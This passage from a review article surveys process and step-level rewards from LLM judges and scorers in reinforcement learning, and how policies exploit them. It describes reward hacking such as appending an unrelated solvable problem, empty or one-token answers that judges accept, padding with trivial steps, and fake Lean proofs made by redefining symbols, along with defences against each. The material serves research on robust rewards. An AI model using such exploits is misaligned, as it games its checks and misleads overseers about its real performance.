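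Yang and colleagues also changed how the program computes the group's average. CAPO counts every token equally, so a long solution affects the average more than a short one. If Mia's failed solution were three times as long as the correct one, with the same share of flagged tokens, CAPO's advantage for its sound steps would shrink from −0.64 to −0.18. Yang and colleagues weight each token by the inverse of its solution's length, which would keep the advantage at −0.64. They can't separate the effect of this weighting from that of the step marks. They also ran each configuration only once unless they noted otherwise. The gain on single attempts amounts to about six of the roughly 187 test problems.

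Their main experiment is outside mathematics. Policies write small web applications in React, a JavaScript library for user interfaces, and the units that receive blame are lines of code. Three sources flag lines:

- the compiler, which subtracts 1 for each line with an error
- a linter, a program that looks for suspicious code
- Claude Sonnet 4.5, which names the three most harmful lines and subtracts 0.1 to 0.3 for each

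The penalty also spreads to neighboring lines, falling by a quarter with each line of distance. The GRPO baseline used the same overall scores for compilation, code quality and appearance, but no line penalties.

By training step 40, more than 80% of the applications compiled with line penalties, while GRPO came close to that rate only near step 90. Compilation is an objective measure, so this evidence of faster learning doesn't depend on a judge's judgment. Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, compared screenshots and chose the new method's pages over GRPO's in 62% to 90% of cases, depending on the stage of training. However, much of the line-level signal came from the compiler, and the comparison with GRPO doesn't show how much the language model's flags contributed.

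In formal mathematics, a program can replace the language model as judge. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) gets its step verdicts from the proof checker Lean. It attaches them to the first token of each tactic (a single command in the proof) and keeps GRPO's reward for the complete proof. This avoids a language model's misjudgements, but it only works for proofs written in Lean.

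### Benchmark accuracy and value in training

In *ScalePRM*, a developer who picked the judge that finds errors most accurately would have ended up with a weaker policy. The judge that only labels steps scored 67.5 on ProcessBench, while the one that writes critiques scored 65.7. But on the three benchmarks the researchers followed during training, the policy reached 34.0% with the first judge as the source of reward and 41.1% with the second. The final results over six benchmarks show a smaller gap in the same direction (44.1% and 47.4%).

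*ScalePRM* attributes the difference to the richer feedback from critiques. But the policy receives only a yes-or-no verdict, not the critiques, so they can help only by making that verdict more accurate or harder to exploit. ProcessBench doesn't directly measure either effect, because the reward depended on the overall verdict rather than the position of the first error, and the policy's solutions kept changing during training.

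Step scorers show a similar mismatch between accuracy and usefulness in training. uPRM, the unsupervised scorer of Gadetsky and colleagues, averages about 48 on ProcessBench, far below the best supervised scorers. Yet using it as the reward raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average accuracy on three benchmarks to 47.3%, compared with 43.2% for a reward based on known answers. With a scorer trained on human labels for the same solutions, the model reached 45.8% before the training run collapsed. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, uPRM beat the known-answer reward by 1.7 points, and the run with the supervised scorer collapsed too early to evaluate. Gadetsky and colleagues conclude that accuracy is an incomplete proxy for a reward model's usefulness.

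More evidence comes from judges that grade whole answers to everyday requests. *CE-RM* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter judge that averaged 77.4 on five reward-model benchmarks, compared with 56.5 for the much larger CompassJudger1-32B. It then used each judge to train Qwen3-8B with GRPO. The policy's score on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, rose from 66.5 to 75.7 with the new judge and to 75.0 with CompassJudger, a difference well within the margin of error. In creative writing, the policy scored 42.9 with the new judge and 27.1 with CompassJudger. The judge that led by 21 points on the benchmarks thus produced a much better policy for creative writing, but one that was barely better on the difficult requests.

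Hu and colleagues attribute part of the problem to benchmarks, many of which test whether a judge can pick the better of two answers. GRPO needs comparable scores for every answer in a group. Most judges that work with criteria choose them after reading the answer, so two answers to the same request may be judged by different standards. The new judge writes its criteria from the request alone and applies them to every answer. A policy trained with a version of the judge that lacked shared criteria scored only 71.0 on Arena-Hard.

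The judge in *RRC* lost most of its lead over a scorer when both were used as rewards, seemingly because of how its output was turned into a reward. *RRC* had the judge compare each new answer with a reference answer and used the judge's probability of preferring the new answer as the reward. On AlpacaEval2, a test of open-ended chat, a policy trained with the judge won 31.4% of comparisons, and one trained with the scorer won 30.5%.

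They suggest that the probability is a poor reward because it ends up near 0 or 1 once the judge has reasoned in text, and it reflects the judge's confidence as well as the answer's quality. They therefore had the same judge compare the answers in a group and used each answer's number of wins as its reward. This raised the win rate from 31.4% to 36.4%. Comparing each pair several times and taking the majority vote raised it to 37.8%.

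## How do models in training exploit the judge?

A policy exploits a judge when training raises its reward through features of the text that don't help solve the problem. The rewards in the previous section mostly improved the policies by a few points, but with small changes to the formula or the formatting rules, some of the same rewards drove accuracy close to zero.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains the cause with a simple model of a judge's score:

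score = true quality + bias + noise

Like random false alarms, the noise largely averages out in training, but the bias doesn't. If a judge accepts every solution that opens in a certain way, the policy can learn to write that opening. The paper is about judges that grade whole answers by a list of criteria, but its model of noise and bias applies equally well to verdicts on steps.

### Solving a different problem

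The most damaging exploit in *ScalePRM* appeared when the judge's overall verdict was the only reward and no rule restricted the format. The policy attempted the given problem, then appended an unrelated problem that it could solve, and the judge assessed the appended problem and gave full reward. Checking the steps did not prevent this. With either of the judges that label steps, the reward reached its maximum within 50 to 100 training steps, while accuracy on MATH-500 and AIME fell to nearly zero. A third judge, which gives only a verdict on the whole solution, worked until about step 400 and then failed suddenly.

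In one example, the policy must find how many minutes Aya takes to walk 9 kilometres at a certain speed, including a stop at a coffee shop. The answer is 204. The policy correctly works out that Aya's original speed was 2.5 kilometres per hour, but gives 2.5 as its answer. It then multiplies a row of two numbers by −1/2, repeats that exercise, and receives a reward of 1. It needed only a few more lines to solve the walking problem, but the reward did not depend on finishing it.

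The remedy is a set of format rules that a program can check. A solution gets a reward of 0 unless it contains exactly one answer field and one boxed expression, with nothing after the answer. The critique-writing judge produced the gains over RLVR described earlier with these rules in place. But the rules only block appended text, so a policy could still get reward for a neat solution to a misread problem.

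CAPO is less exposed, because an appended exercise can't turn a wrong final answer into a right one under its rule-based check.

### Empty answers

A judge can also accept a response that contains no solution at all. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025, a different group from GenPRM's) discovered this when a training run collapsed, as they report in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and consisted only of a phrase that normally introduces a solution. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which CAPO also uses, only had to compare each response with a reference answer, but it consistently accepted these responses even though they contained no answer.

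The researchers then tested ten such responses, some of them only a punctuation mark or a blank space, on five sets of questions. The table shows how often the judges accepted them.

| Judge | Average | Highest rate for one response on one set |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.6% | 31.0% |
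| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained as a judge | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained with extra negative examples | 0.1% | 2.9% |

The two models that Xie and colleagues used as judges were the most easily fooled in the table. Within the Qwen family, the 72-billion-parameter model was easier to fool than the 7-billion-parameter one. It accepted five times as many empty responses, even though it agreed with human verdicts on ordinary responses more often.

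One possible reason is that a large model solves the problem itself and compares its own answer with the reference, instead of reading the response. This would explain why leaving the question out of the prompt helped so much on MATH, where it cut the 72-billion-parameter model's acceptance rate from 78.7% to 2.8%. On a set of general reasoning questions, the rate only fell from 62.3% to 50.1%. Leaving out the question is also of little use for judging steps, because a judge has to see the problem to tell whether a step follows from it.

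Asking for a critique first and taking a majority vote of five lowered the large model's average from 66.8% to 50.9% but raised the small model's from 12.6% to 40.4%.

Retraining worked much better. Zhao and colleagues started with 160,000 responses that a larger model had marked correct or incorrect. For 20,000 of the questions, they had GPT-4o-mini write a new solution, kept only its first sentence, and labelled it incorrect. A typical first sentence says what the solution will do without doing any of it. They then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on all 180,000 examples. The last row of the table shows its results. A 32-billion-parameter version accepted 0.8% of the empty responses. None of the ten test responses appeared in the added data.

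The extra examples barely reduced the smaller judge's ordinary accuracy. Its agreement with human verdicts, corrected for chance, was 0.90, compared with 0.91 for the same base model without them. Ordinary training as a judge had already removed most of the weakness, lowering the average rate from 12.6% to 1.1%. The further drop from the extra examples matters more than that low average suggests, because the highest rate fell from 11.5% to 2.9%, and a policy in training can settle on the one response that works best.

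### Which flaw a policy finds first

A flaw in the judge affects training only if the policy sometimes produces the text that triggers it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combine the two conditions in a quantity they call exposure:

exposure = responses per training step × share of responses with the pattern × share of those that the judge accepts

Suppose each training step samples 256 responses. A pattern that appears in 1% of responses and fools the judge 90% of the time earns about 2.3 rewards per step. A pattern that appears in 4% and fools the judge 60% of the time earns about 6.1, so training should reinforce it first, even though the judge catches it more often.

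Lyu and colleagues tested this with a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, seven judges that compared final answers with a reference, and 14 patterns of worthless response, including the one that caused the collapse above. On its own, the policy wrote such responses only 19 times in about 175,000 samples, so the researchers added them to its fine-tuning data. The policy then exploited the judge in 12 of 36 training runs. The pattern with the highest exposure came first in all 12, while the one the judge accepted most often came first in only 6.

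Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, which the untrained policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. GRPO's normalization probably explains this, because it gives a rewarded response a larger advantage when few others in its group are rewarded, as happens on hard problems. In a group of eight, an empty response that earns the only reward has an advantage of about 2.5. If six responses earn a reward, each has an advantage of only about 0.5.

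This also limits what a single patch can achieve. In four repeated runs, a rule rejected one pattern. In two of them, the rule blocked the pattern the judge accepted most often, but the policy had originally exploited a different pattern and did so again. In the other two, the rule blocked the pattern the policy had originally exploited, and the policy switched to another after a delay of only 10 or 20 training steps.

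Newer judges vary in how well they resist these patterns. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, released in 2026, rejected nearly all of them, but on 85% of problems it accepted one that consists of a single symbol. Qwen3.8-27B, also from 2026, accepted each pattern on at most 1.5% of problems.

In the three control runs without added patterns, the policy didn't exploit the judge within 300 steps. These exploits are therefore unlikely to arise on their own in a short run at this scale. The collapse that Zhao and colleagues observed shows that a longer run or a different policy could still produce them.

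### More steps, or only one

A policy can also exploit the formula that turns verdicts into a reward, even if every verdict is correct. In *ScalePRM*, 40% of the step-augmented reward depends on the share of sound steps. Mia's solution received 0.24 under this formula. If the policy adds 15 trivial but correct steps, such as restating that Mia buys notebooks, the share rises from 3 out of 5 to 18 out of 20, and the reward rises to 0.36.

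The padded solution still earns less than one the judge accepts as a whole, which gets at least 0.6. But in a group where every solution fails, padding can determine which one GRPO reinforces. If the group consists only of the two versions of Mia's solution, the padded one gets an advantage of +1 and the original gets −1, even though both contain the same mistakes.

The policy in *ScalePRM* learned to pad its solutions. It solved one problem about number bases in 19 steps early in training and in 39 steps later. Both solutions reach the right answer, but the longer one wrongly lists 14 among the divisors greater than 16 before discarding it. If the judge flagged that step, the reward would fall by about 0.01, half as much as it would in a 19-step solution.

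The selective advantage, which discourages only the steps that the judge flags in a failed solution, led to even more padding. As solutions grew longer, the judge found fewer of their mistakes, so failed solutions were hardly penalized while successful ones kept their full reward. These runs had no penalty on the number of steps, and *ScalePRM* suggests adding one as a remedy.

The global step reward had the opposite effect. It divides each step's reward by the number of steps, and the policy learned to write the whole solution as a single step. Mia's three sound steps earn +0.2 each and the two mistakes −0.2 each, for a total of +0.2, while a single step judged correct earns +1. The judge still split such a step into parts when checking it, but it usually marked the first part as correct, which was enough for a positive reward. For Mia, the first part would be 4 × 6 = 24, which is right.

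These exploits come from the formulas, so a step scorer would be vulnerable to them too. Padding can occur even when no model assesses the steps. *Monitorable Chart Reasoning Agents via Verifiable Process Rewards* (2026) rewarded models for longer reasoning about charts, and some padded it with placeholder steps. Training could then collapse without recovering. The researchers reduced the problem by raising the length requirement gradually, giving half the reward at 100 tokens and the full reward only at a higher threshold.

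A judge that is itself being trained can exploit a count in the same way. Wang and colleagues first rewarded their judge for the share of a human critique's points that it also made, and the judge learned to write far too many points. They then switched to a measure that also penalizes unnecessary points. Late in a long run, the judge began repeating identical points, which raised its process reward while its outcome reward fell. In response, they told the model that compared the critiques to check for repetition first.

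*Cliff* (2026) works out when padding can't pay. Its reward is based on the first mistake that a judge finds, and it can give partial credit for the sound tokens before that mistake. Ignoring the tokens after the mistake, the total advantage of a wrong solution is

L × (λ × A − b)

Here L is the number of sound tokens before the mistake, A is the advantage per token in a right solution before any deduction, b is a small amount deducted per token, and λ is the share of A that sound tokens in a wrong solution receive. Suppose A is 1, b is 0.05 and a right solution has 300 tokens, so its total advantage is 285. If λ is 0.4, a wrong solution with 1,000 sound tokens totals 350, more than the right one. If λ is 0.2, it totals only 150, but each extra sound token still adds 0.15.

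Lengthening a wrong solution brings no gain only if λ × A does not exceed b. That limit would leave almost no partial credit, so *Cliff* sets λ to 0 in its main experiments. But it notes that a longer sound beginning is sometimes real progress. The judge's verdict determines whether the extra text counts as reasoning or padding, whatever the value of λ.

### What step scorers reward

Step scorers also have biases. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on problems from AIME 2024 with a step scorer as the only source of reward. With the 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork scorer, the reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3% to 4%. With the Qwen team's 7-billion-parameter scorer, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero.

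Tiwari and colleagues tested what the Skywork scorer was rewarding by rephrasing the trained policy's solutions to AIME 2025 problems without changing the mathematics. Training had raised the average reward from 0.246 to 0.641. Rephrasing lowered it to 0.472, removing 43% of the gain, and they attribute that share to style. Rephrasing ordinary solutions had barely changed the larger Skywork scorer's scores, which suggests that the policy had found wording the scorer particularly favoured. The other 57% of the gain survived rephrasing, but the policy's accuracy was near zero, so it is hardly evidence of better reasoning.

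The test conditions were extreme because a policy this small almost never solves an AIME problem. Training had very few correct solutions to reinforce, so the reward could rise mainly through flawed ones. The researchers also did not include a check of the final answer. Gadetsky and colleagues improved small mathematical policies using step scorers as the reward, although two of their runs also collapsed.

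The researchers also searched directly for token strings that raise a scorer's output on flawed solutions. These searches worked very well on the smallest scorer, but much less well or not at all on the two larger ones.

Other tests suggest that scorers share some of the judges' weaknesses. When Tiwari and colleagues paired a solution with an unrelated problem, the score fell by an average of only 0.32 for the Qwen scorer and 0.20 for the larger Skywork scorer. Neither scorer reliably checks that a solution answers the question, so a model in training might also be able to exploit scorers by appending a different problem.

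A scorer can also inherit a bias from its training labels. *Unlocking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning via Process Reward Model* (2025) trained a scorer for problems that combine text and images. The labels marked every step after the first error as wrong, so the scorer tended to give later steps low scores. The researchers tried adding the average step score to the outcome reward, and separately tried rewarding each step with its own score. With both rewards, the policy wrote shorter solutions with fewer steps and was less accurate than with plain GRPO.

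The remedy was to use only sharp relative drops in the scores, such as a fall from 0.8 to 0.3 (62.5%). A right solution gets a reward of 1 if it has no sharp drop and somewhat less if it has one, while a wrong solution gets 0. The scorer can then only reduce the reward of a right solution, so high scores can't raise the reward of a wrong one. Training with this reward raised the policy's average on six benchmarks from 54.7% to 58.2%.

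### Agreement in place of a judge

Training can work without judges or scorers by rewarding agreement among the policy's own solutions. *ScalePRM* tested this by treating the most common answer among 16 solutions as correct. Accuracy initially kept pace with RLVR but collapsed after 150 training steps because the policy had learned to give the same wrong answer every time. Once all 16 solutions agree, GRPO has no training signal with which to correct the policy.

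Rewarding the policy's certainty about its own text failed in a similar way. The reward rose steadily, but accuracy collapsed after 150 steps as the policy wrote confident wrong answers.

*ScalePRM* also successfully used agreement to label the steps for its judges, but the verifier that cast those votes wasn't being trained to agree. Rewarding a policy for agreement encourages it to make identical errors.

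### The safety of saying little

The policy that Tiwari and colleagues trained with the Qwen scorer ended up writing only an introductory sentence, the same one for every problem. Zhao and colleagues saw a similar collapse, but the cause was different. Their judge had to decide whether a response matched the reference answer, so accepting an empty response was a mistake. The Qwen scorer checks for wrong steps, and an introductory sentence contains none, so the high score was arguably correct, even though it was a poor reward for solving problems.

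The researchers made this worse by using the lowest step score as the reward for the whole solution, so an additional step could lower the reward but never raise it. For a policy that seldom solves a problem, the safest choice is to stop before making any claim.

Adding up the step scores leads to a different exploit. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) credited each step with the sum of its own score and all later ones, and the policy learned to plan without solving. In their nine-step example, the first three steps only plan the solution and the other six contain several errors. The planning steps have advantages of +2.54, +1.57 and +0.82, while all six solution steps have negative ones. The researchers therefore let only the worst step determine the credit, which makes all nine advantages in the example negative and puts the largest penalty on the first wrong step.

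With this rule, their policies did about as well as policies trained on known answers, with 30% as many training steps. When they summed the scores instead, training collapsed almost immediately. But Cheng and colleagues also saw policies that wrote only one reasoning step or none, like the one trained with the Qwen scorer. They got their best model by also checking the final answer on a tenth of the problems, which gives the policy an incentive to finish a solution.

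When CAPO's step penalty is too large, it also rewards caution. Xie and colleagues found that with a penalty of 5, which lowered accuracy, the policy filled its longer solutions with simple, correct steps. Suppose a group contains one fully correct solution and three copies of Mia's failed one, all equally long. With a penalty of 1, the sound steps in the failed solutions have an advantage of −0.18. With a penalty of 5, the group's average is so low that the same steps have an advantage of +0.37. The policy then learns to write sound steps whether or not they lead to the answer.

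Length alone doesn't reveal this exploit. CAPO's solutions also grew longer with the recommended penalty of 1, but accuracy rose with them.

Keeping the penalty below the reward for a right answer helps only if the group contains a right answer. Suppose a group consists of Mia's 50-token solution, with two flagged steps, and an empty opening of 10 tokens that the judge doesn't flag. Under CAPO's recommended weights, the tokens in the opening and in Mia's sound steps have an advantage of +0.71, while those in her mistakes have −1.41. Training therefore reinforces each token of the empty opening as strongly as each token of sound reasoning. If the group also contains one correct 50-token solution, the opening's advantage drops to −0.60.

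Xie and colleagues don't report a collapse of this kind, perhaps because their policies solved enough of the training problems. Skipping groups without a right answer could avoid the risk, but then CAPO couldn't learn from problems that the policy never solves.

Agents can also put off finishing a task. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) trained a model to edit videos with software tools, using a judge to reward good working habits such as inspecting the footage and reflecting on results. After 30 updates, this process reward was still rising but the outcome reward was falling. The agent kept gathering evidence and often used up its allowed interactions before producing a final edit. Each action could look sensible to a judge even when the task remained unfinished.

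The researchers reduced the weight of the process reward to zero between updates 20 and 30, and after that rewarded only the outcome. This mitigated the exploit, and the agent still reflected more often than under a constant weight. But its average score on three types of task was 0.568, compared with 0.559 for training on the outcome alone, so little measurable benefit from the process reward remained.

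## Can a judge be made harder to fool?

The format rules in *ScalePRM* and the retrained judge of Zhao and colleagues blocked exploits that policies had already found. Other methods try to prepare a judge for errors nobody has seen, or take part of the decision away from it. Several of these methods have produced better policies, but few experiments measure whether a policy could still exploit the improved judge.

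### Training against a generator of errors

A fixed set of flawed solutions covers only the mistakes that someone has collected. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) train a generator to produce new mistakes by rewriting correct steps from reference solutions. A step scorer then reads the problem, the earlier steps and the rewritten step, and classifies it as correct or incorrect. Both models start from Llama-3.1-8B, and training alternates between them every five updates.

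A program decides whether the rewritten step is really wrong. It compares the step with the original, for instance by simplifying both formulas, evaluating them at several values or checking their units. The rewards follow from its decision and the scorer's verdict:

| Rewritten step | Scorer's verdict | Generator's reward | Scorer's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Correct | +1 | −1 |
| Wrong | Incorrect | 0 | +1 |
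| Still correct | Correct | −1 | +1 |
| Still correct | Incorrect | −1 | −1 |

If the generator changes 3 × 2 = 6 to 3 × 2 = 5 in a correct solution to Mia's problem, it earns a point only if the scorer accepts the change. Once the scorer catches miscalculations, the generator needs subtler errors. One of the training problems is to find the probability of rolling a 2 on the second roll of a die with the faces 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8. If the first roll is odd, the odd numbers on the die double before the second roll, and if it is even, the even numbers halve. After 500 training steps, the generator miscounted the odd faces. After 3,000, it correctly found a probability of 1/3 after an odd first roll and 1/6 after an even one, but then weighted the two cases equally and got 1/4. An even first roll is twice as likely as an odd one, so the correct answer is 2/9.

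The resulting scorer worked well as a reward. When Juneja and colleagues used it to train Gemma-3-12B with GRPO, the model's accuracy averaged 56.9% over five benchmarks, compared with 52.5% for the strongest earlier scorer they tested and 49.8% for an outcome reward. In a second test, they used the scorer to choose among candidate steps while a model was solving a problem. The paper reports a lead of 3.4 points over the earlier scorer, but the lead calculated from the individual scores is only 2.3. For one of the four models, the published averages differ by 12.6 points, which is more than the new scorer's largest lead on any single benchmark, 6.4 points.

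The paper also gives proofs that the game has an equilibrium, a state in which neither model can gain by changing alone, and that training converges to it quickly. The convergence proof relies on penalties that keep each model close to its starting point. These penalties make each model's objective well behaved when the other model is fixed, but they don't guarantee convergence in general, because the models' effects on each other can outweigh them. The existence proof concerns the probabilities of the models' outputs rather than the network weights that training adjusts, and the researchers say in a footnote that they don't claim to find the equilibrium. Even at an equilibrium, the scorer would be well adapted only to the errors that this generator can write.

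The scorer missed some errors. It accepted a solution that applied the alternating series test to a series whose signs change in blocks rather than at every term, and an inequality proof that used a theorem outside the range where it holds. Juneja and colleagues suspect that their generator rarely produces errors like these, in which a theorem is applied when its conditions aren't met.

To count as an error, a rewritten step must also stay close to the original step in wording and be between half and twice its length. The generator therefore gets no credit for an empty introduction or an appended problem, both exploits that policies have found.

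### Updating the judge along with the policy

While a judge stays fixed, a policy can keep searching for its weaknesses. *RL Tango* (2025) updates the judge once for every three updates of the policy. The judge reads the complete solution, writes a verdict on each step and then one on the whole. The policy's advantage combines these step verdicts with a rule-based check of the answer:

advantage = (1 − α) × outcome advantage + α × step advantage

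With GRPO, the weight α shrinks from 0.1 to 0.001, so the judge has the most influence early in training and very little at the end. The step part of the reward has the same form as the global step reward in *ScalePRM*, and that reward taught a policy to write its whole solution as a single step. In *RL Tango*, the small weight and the answer check limit how much reward a policy can get from such an exploit.

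The known answers also keep the policy and the judge from agreeing on a wrong result. The judge earns 1 point if its overall verdict matches the answer check, plus up to 0.8 for correct formatting. If it approves Mia's solution ending in 18.10 dollars, it doesn't earn the point, and the policy still gets nothing from the answer check.

This safeguard doesn't cover the steps. If a solution contains 3 × 2 = 5 but still reaches the correct answer of 23 dollars, the judge gets its point only if it approves the solution. The judge trains without step labels, so its reward never directly corrects a wrong verdict on a step. Training can therefore still lead the policy to produce, and the judge to approve, bad reasoning that reaches right answers.

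Early in training, most solutions are wrong, so the judge can get nearly full reward by rejecting everything. The researchers saw this happen. They now weight each solution in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of solutions of its kind, right or wrong. If 90 of 100 solutions are wrong, each of the 10 right ones counts three times as much as a wrong one.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 46.1% on five mathematical benchmarks with this method, compared with 37.0% under GRPO. The gains on MATH-500 (from 74.6% to 81.4%) and OlympiadBench (from 36.9% to 43.9%) are more reliable than the results on the other three benchmarks, which have only 30 or 40 problems each. The policy took 60 updates to match the accuracy GRPO reached after 200, but this comparison leaves out the judge's computation.

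The judge remained weak, with a balanced F1 of 43.9 on ProcessBench, compared with 73.5 for the Qwen team's step scorer of the same size. Evidently, a judge that is often wrong about where errors occur can still help a policy when most of the reward comes from a reliable answer check.

A smaller experiment compared training with a frozen judge, an updated judge, and no judge. The task was to join the last letters of a list of words, so a program could verify every step. With the frozen judge, a 1.5-billion-parameter policy made no progress for 20 updates and ended up less accurate than one trained without a judge. Updating the judge along with the policy produced the best policy. However, the frozen judge was inaccurate from the start, so the result shows the value of improving a weak judge but is little evidence of how to protect a good one.

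*RL Tango* also argues that the randomness of sampled verdicts makes the judge harder to exploit. This probably helps little, because policies exploit a judge's systematic errors, which randomness doesn't remove.

### Checking the critique

Proofs often have no final answer that could keep a judge honest. For these, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, train a verifier that lists the faults in a proof and then gives it a score of 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (minor errors or gaps) or 0 (fatally flawed). Experts scored a set of proofs, and the verifier's reward depended on how close it came to their scores:

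reward = 1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|

This reward does not depend on the list of faults. Suppose a proof divides by a quantity that may be zero, and an expert gives it 0. A verifier that misses the division, invents a fault elsewhere and also gives 0 earns the full reward. Shao and colleagues therefore had experts rate the verifier's analyses, and used the ratings to train a second model, the meta-verifier. It assesses whether the listed faults exist and whether they justify the score. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so an invented fault lowers the verifier's reward even if the score is right.

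The average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed as accurate as before. But the ratings came from the meta-verifier, and training had rewarded the verifier for raising them. Some of the increase could therefore reflect the meta-verifier's biases, and new ratings by experts would show whether it does.

The researchers then trained a prover, the policy in this setup, to write a proof followed by an assessment of it:

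reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × accuracy of the prover's own score × quality of its analysis

The verifier scores the proof, and the meta-verifier's criteria are used to judge the quality of the analysis. The next table shows the highest reward the prover can earn for each kind of proof.

| Verifier's score for the proof | Prover gives itself the same score | Prover gives itself 1 |
|---|---|---|
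| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.24 | 0.00 |

The prover gets more reward for admitting a fault in its proof than for hiding it, and the most for repairing it. Without this training, it tended to call its own proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws.

As the prover improved, its errors became harder for people to label, so the researchers automated the labelling. They sampled many analyses of each proof and ran the meta-verifier several times on each one that reported a fault. An analysis was upheld if most of these checks confirmed it. If enough of the analyses giving the lowest score were upheld, the proof received that score. If no reported fault was upheld, the proof received a 1. The remaining proofs went to experts or were left out. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely, and its labels agreed well with experts'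 judgements in quality checks.

If every analysis misses an error, the procedure labels the flawed proof as correct and adds it to the training data. The prover also starts each round from the verifier's weights, so the two models probably make some of the same mistakes.

Human experts graded the final proofs, so the results are good evidence that the verifier's approval was a sign of a correct proof. The system solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates in which the best human scored 90. It started with 64 proofs per problem and 64 analyses of each proof, then revised the proofs for up to 16 rounds, which took a great deal of computation. Every fully solved problem had a proof that passed all 64 analyses. The researchers did not report results for a prover trained without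 the meta-verifier, so how much the meta-verifier contributed is unknown.

Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *QED-Nano*, trained a much smaller, 4-billion-parameter prover with gpt-oss-20B, an ordinary language model, as the judge. Gemini 3 Pro wrote a marking scheme for each problem, listing points for intermediate results, claims that earn no points, and deductions for particular gaps. The judge graded each proof by this scheme. Like a reference solution, a scheme gives the judge specific things to check.

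The prover first learned to imitate proofs by DeepSeekMath-V2. Reinforcement learning then raised its score, as graded by Gemini 3 Pro, from 33.3% to 44.9% on one set of proof problems, but only from 39.5% to 40.0% on another. The best evidence of real progress comes from a third set, of Olympiad-level problems with checkable answers. Accuracy there rose from 57.5% to 67.5%, even though the prover hadn't trained on questions of that kind.

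An experienced human grader also read a sample of the proofs and found no clear sign of reward hacking. Gemini's grades were occasionally a little higher than the grader's, and the two differed substantially on only one problem, where a long calculation contained an algebraic error. But this check compared the grader's grades with Gemini's, not with those of gpt-oss-20B, the judge that the prover could have learned to exploit.

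### Verdicts from programs and proof checkers

A program's output doesn't depend on how confident a solution sounds. GenPRM's judge uses programs to check steps, but it still decides what to compute. If a solution wrongly assumes that Mia bought 2 pens, a program that checks 2 × 2 = 4 will confirm the step.

*Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses formal tools to label training data. A language model writes a solution in a formal language, and a solver or proof checker tests each step. Suppose the premises are A, "A implies B" and "B implies C". Deriving B from A and "A implies B" is valid, but deriving C from B and "A implies B" is not, because the step cites the wrong rule. The solver detects this by testing whether the cited statements could all be true while the conclusion is false. Each test is independent, so the training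 set can also label steps after the first error on their own merits, which few others do.

Kamoi and colleagues labelled 40,000 steps in logic puzzles and in formal proofs about grade-school problems, and trained step scorers on them. The scorers also became better at judging ordinary written mathematics. On ProcessBench, the share of comparisons in which a correct step scored higher than a wrong one rose from 67.4% to 77.3% for a scorer based on Llama 3.1 8B, and from 75.9% to 85.8% for one based on Qwen2.5-7B. When the scorers chose among seven solutions to a mathematical problem, accuracy rose by less than 2 points.

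Formal labels can also make a scorer too strict. One solution rounded 5.444… to 5.44 in an intermediate step, which did no harm because the problem asked for a whole number. Training on formal labels lowered the score of this step from 1.00 to 0.68. More fundamentally, the proof checker supplies only the labels. The scorer is still a neural network, and a policy trained against it could learn to produce text that the scorer overrates.

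Running the checker during training avoids this. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) checks each step against the declared input and output types of the operation it uses. It contrasts this with process reward models, which predict whether a step is right. The type check is reliable but narrow. In Mia's case, it could confirm that the change is an amount of money, but it would accept the incorrect 18.10 dollars as well as the correct 23.

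The proof checker Lean can verify much more, including whether a proof establishes its theorem, but policies have still found ways around the programs that connect it to the reward. In *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026), the policy could add its own commands and definitions to a proof, which was meant to help with difficult theorems. It learned to write fake proofs that passed the existing checks. In Lean, for example, a definition placed before a theorem can change the meaning of a symbol in it, which makes the claim easier to prove without changing the theorem's text.

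The researchers wrote a parser that checks each proof's structure for such tricks, then resumed training from step 80 with the repaired reward. The cheating largely stopped, and the share of valid proofs rose. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) calls for auditing proofs at the level of Lean's kernel, the small core program that checks every inference, rather than relying on a message that the proof compiled.

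### Searching for failures before training

A developer can also attack a judge before using it as a reward. In *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, Shihab and Afrin (2026) take correct solutions and search for edits that make the final answer wrong while raising the judge's score. Their search keeps the most successful edit in each of 25 categories (five kinds of edit at five strengths), whereas an ordinary search for the highest score tends to return many versions of one trick. The edits include confident but unjustified conclusions, added "verification" steps and repetition of the wrong answer.

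The tests covered step scorers, not judges that write text. The Qwen team's 7-billion-parameter scorer had a clear weakness when a solution's score was the average of its step scores. The search found 44 successful edits across 17% of the 107 problems and 10 of the 25 categories. The largest increase in score was 0.294 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Nearly all the successful edits worked by padding. If a solution has k steps and the edit adds m more, the average changes by

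m ÷ (k + m) × (average score of the added steps − average score of the original steps)

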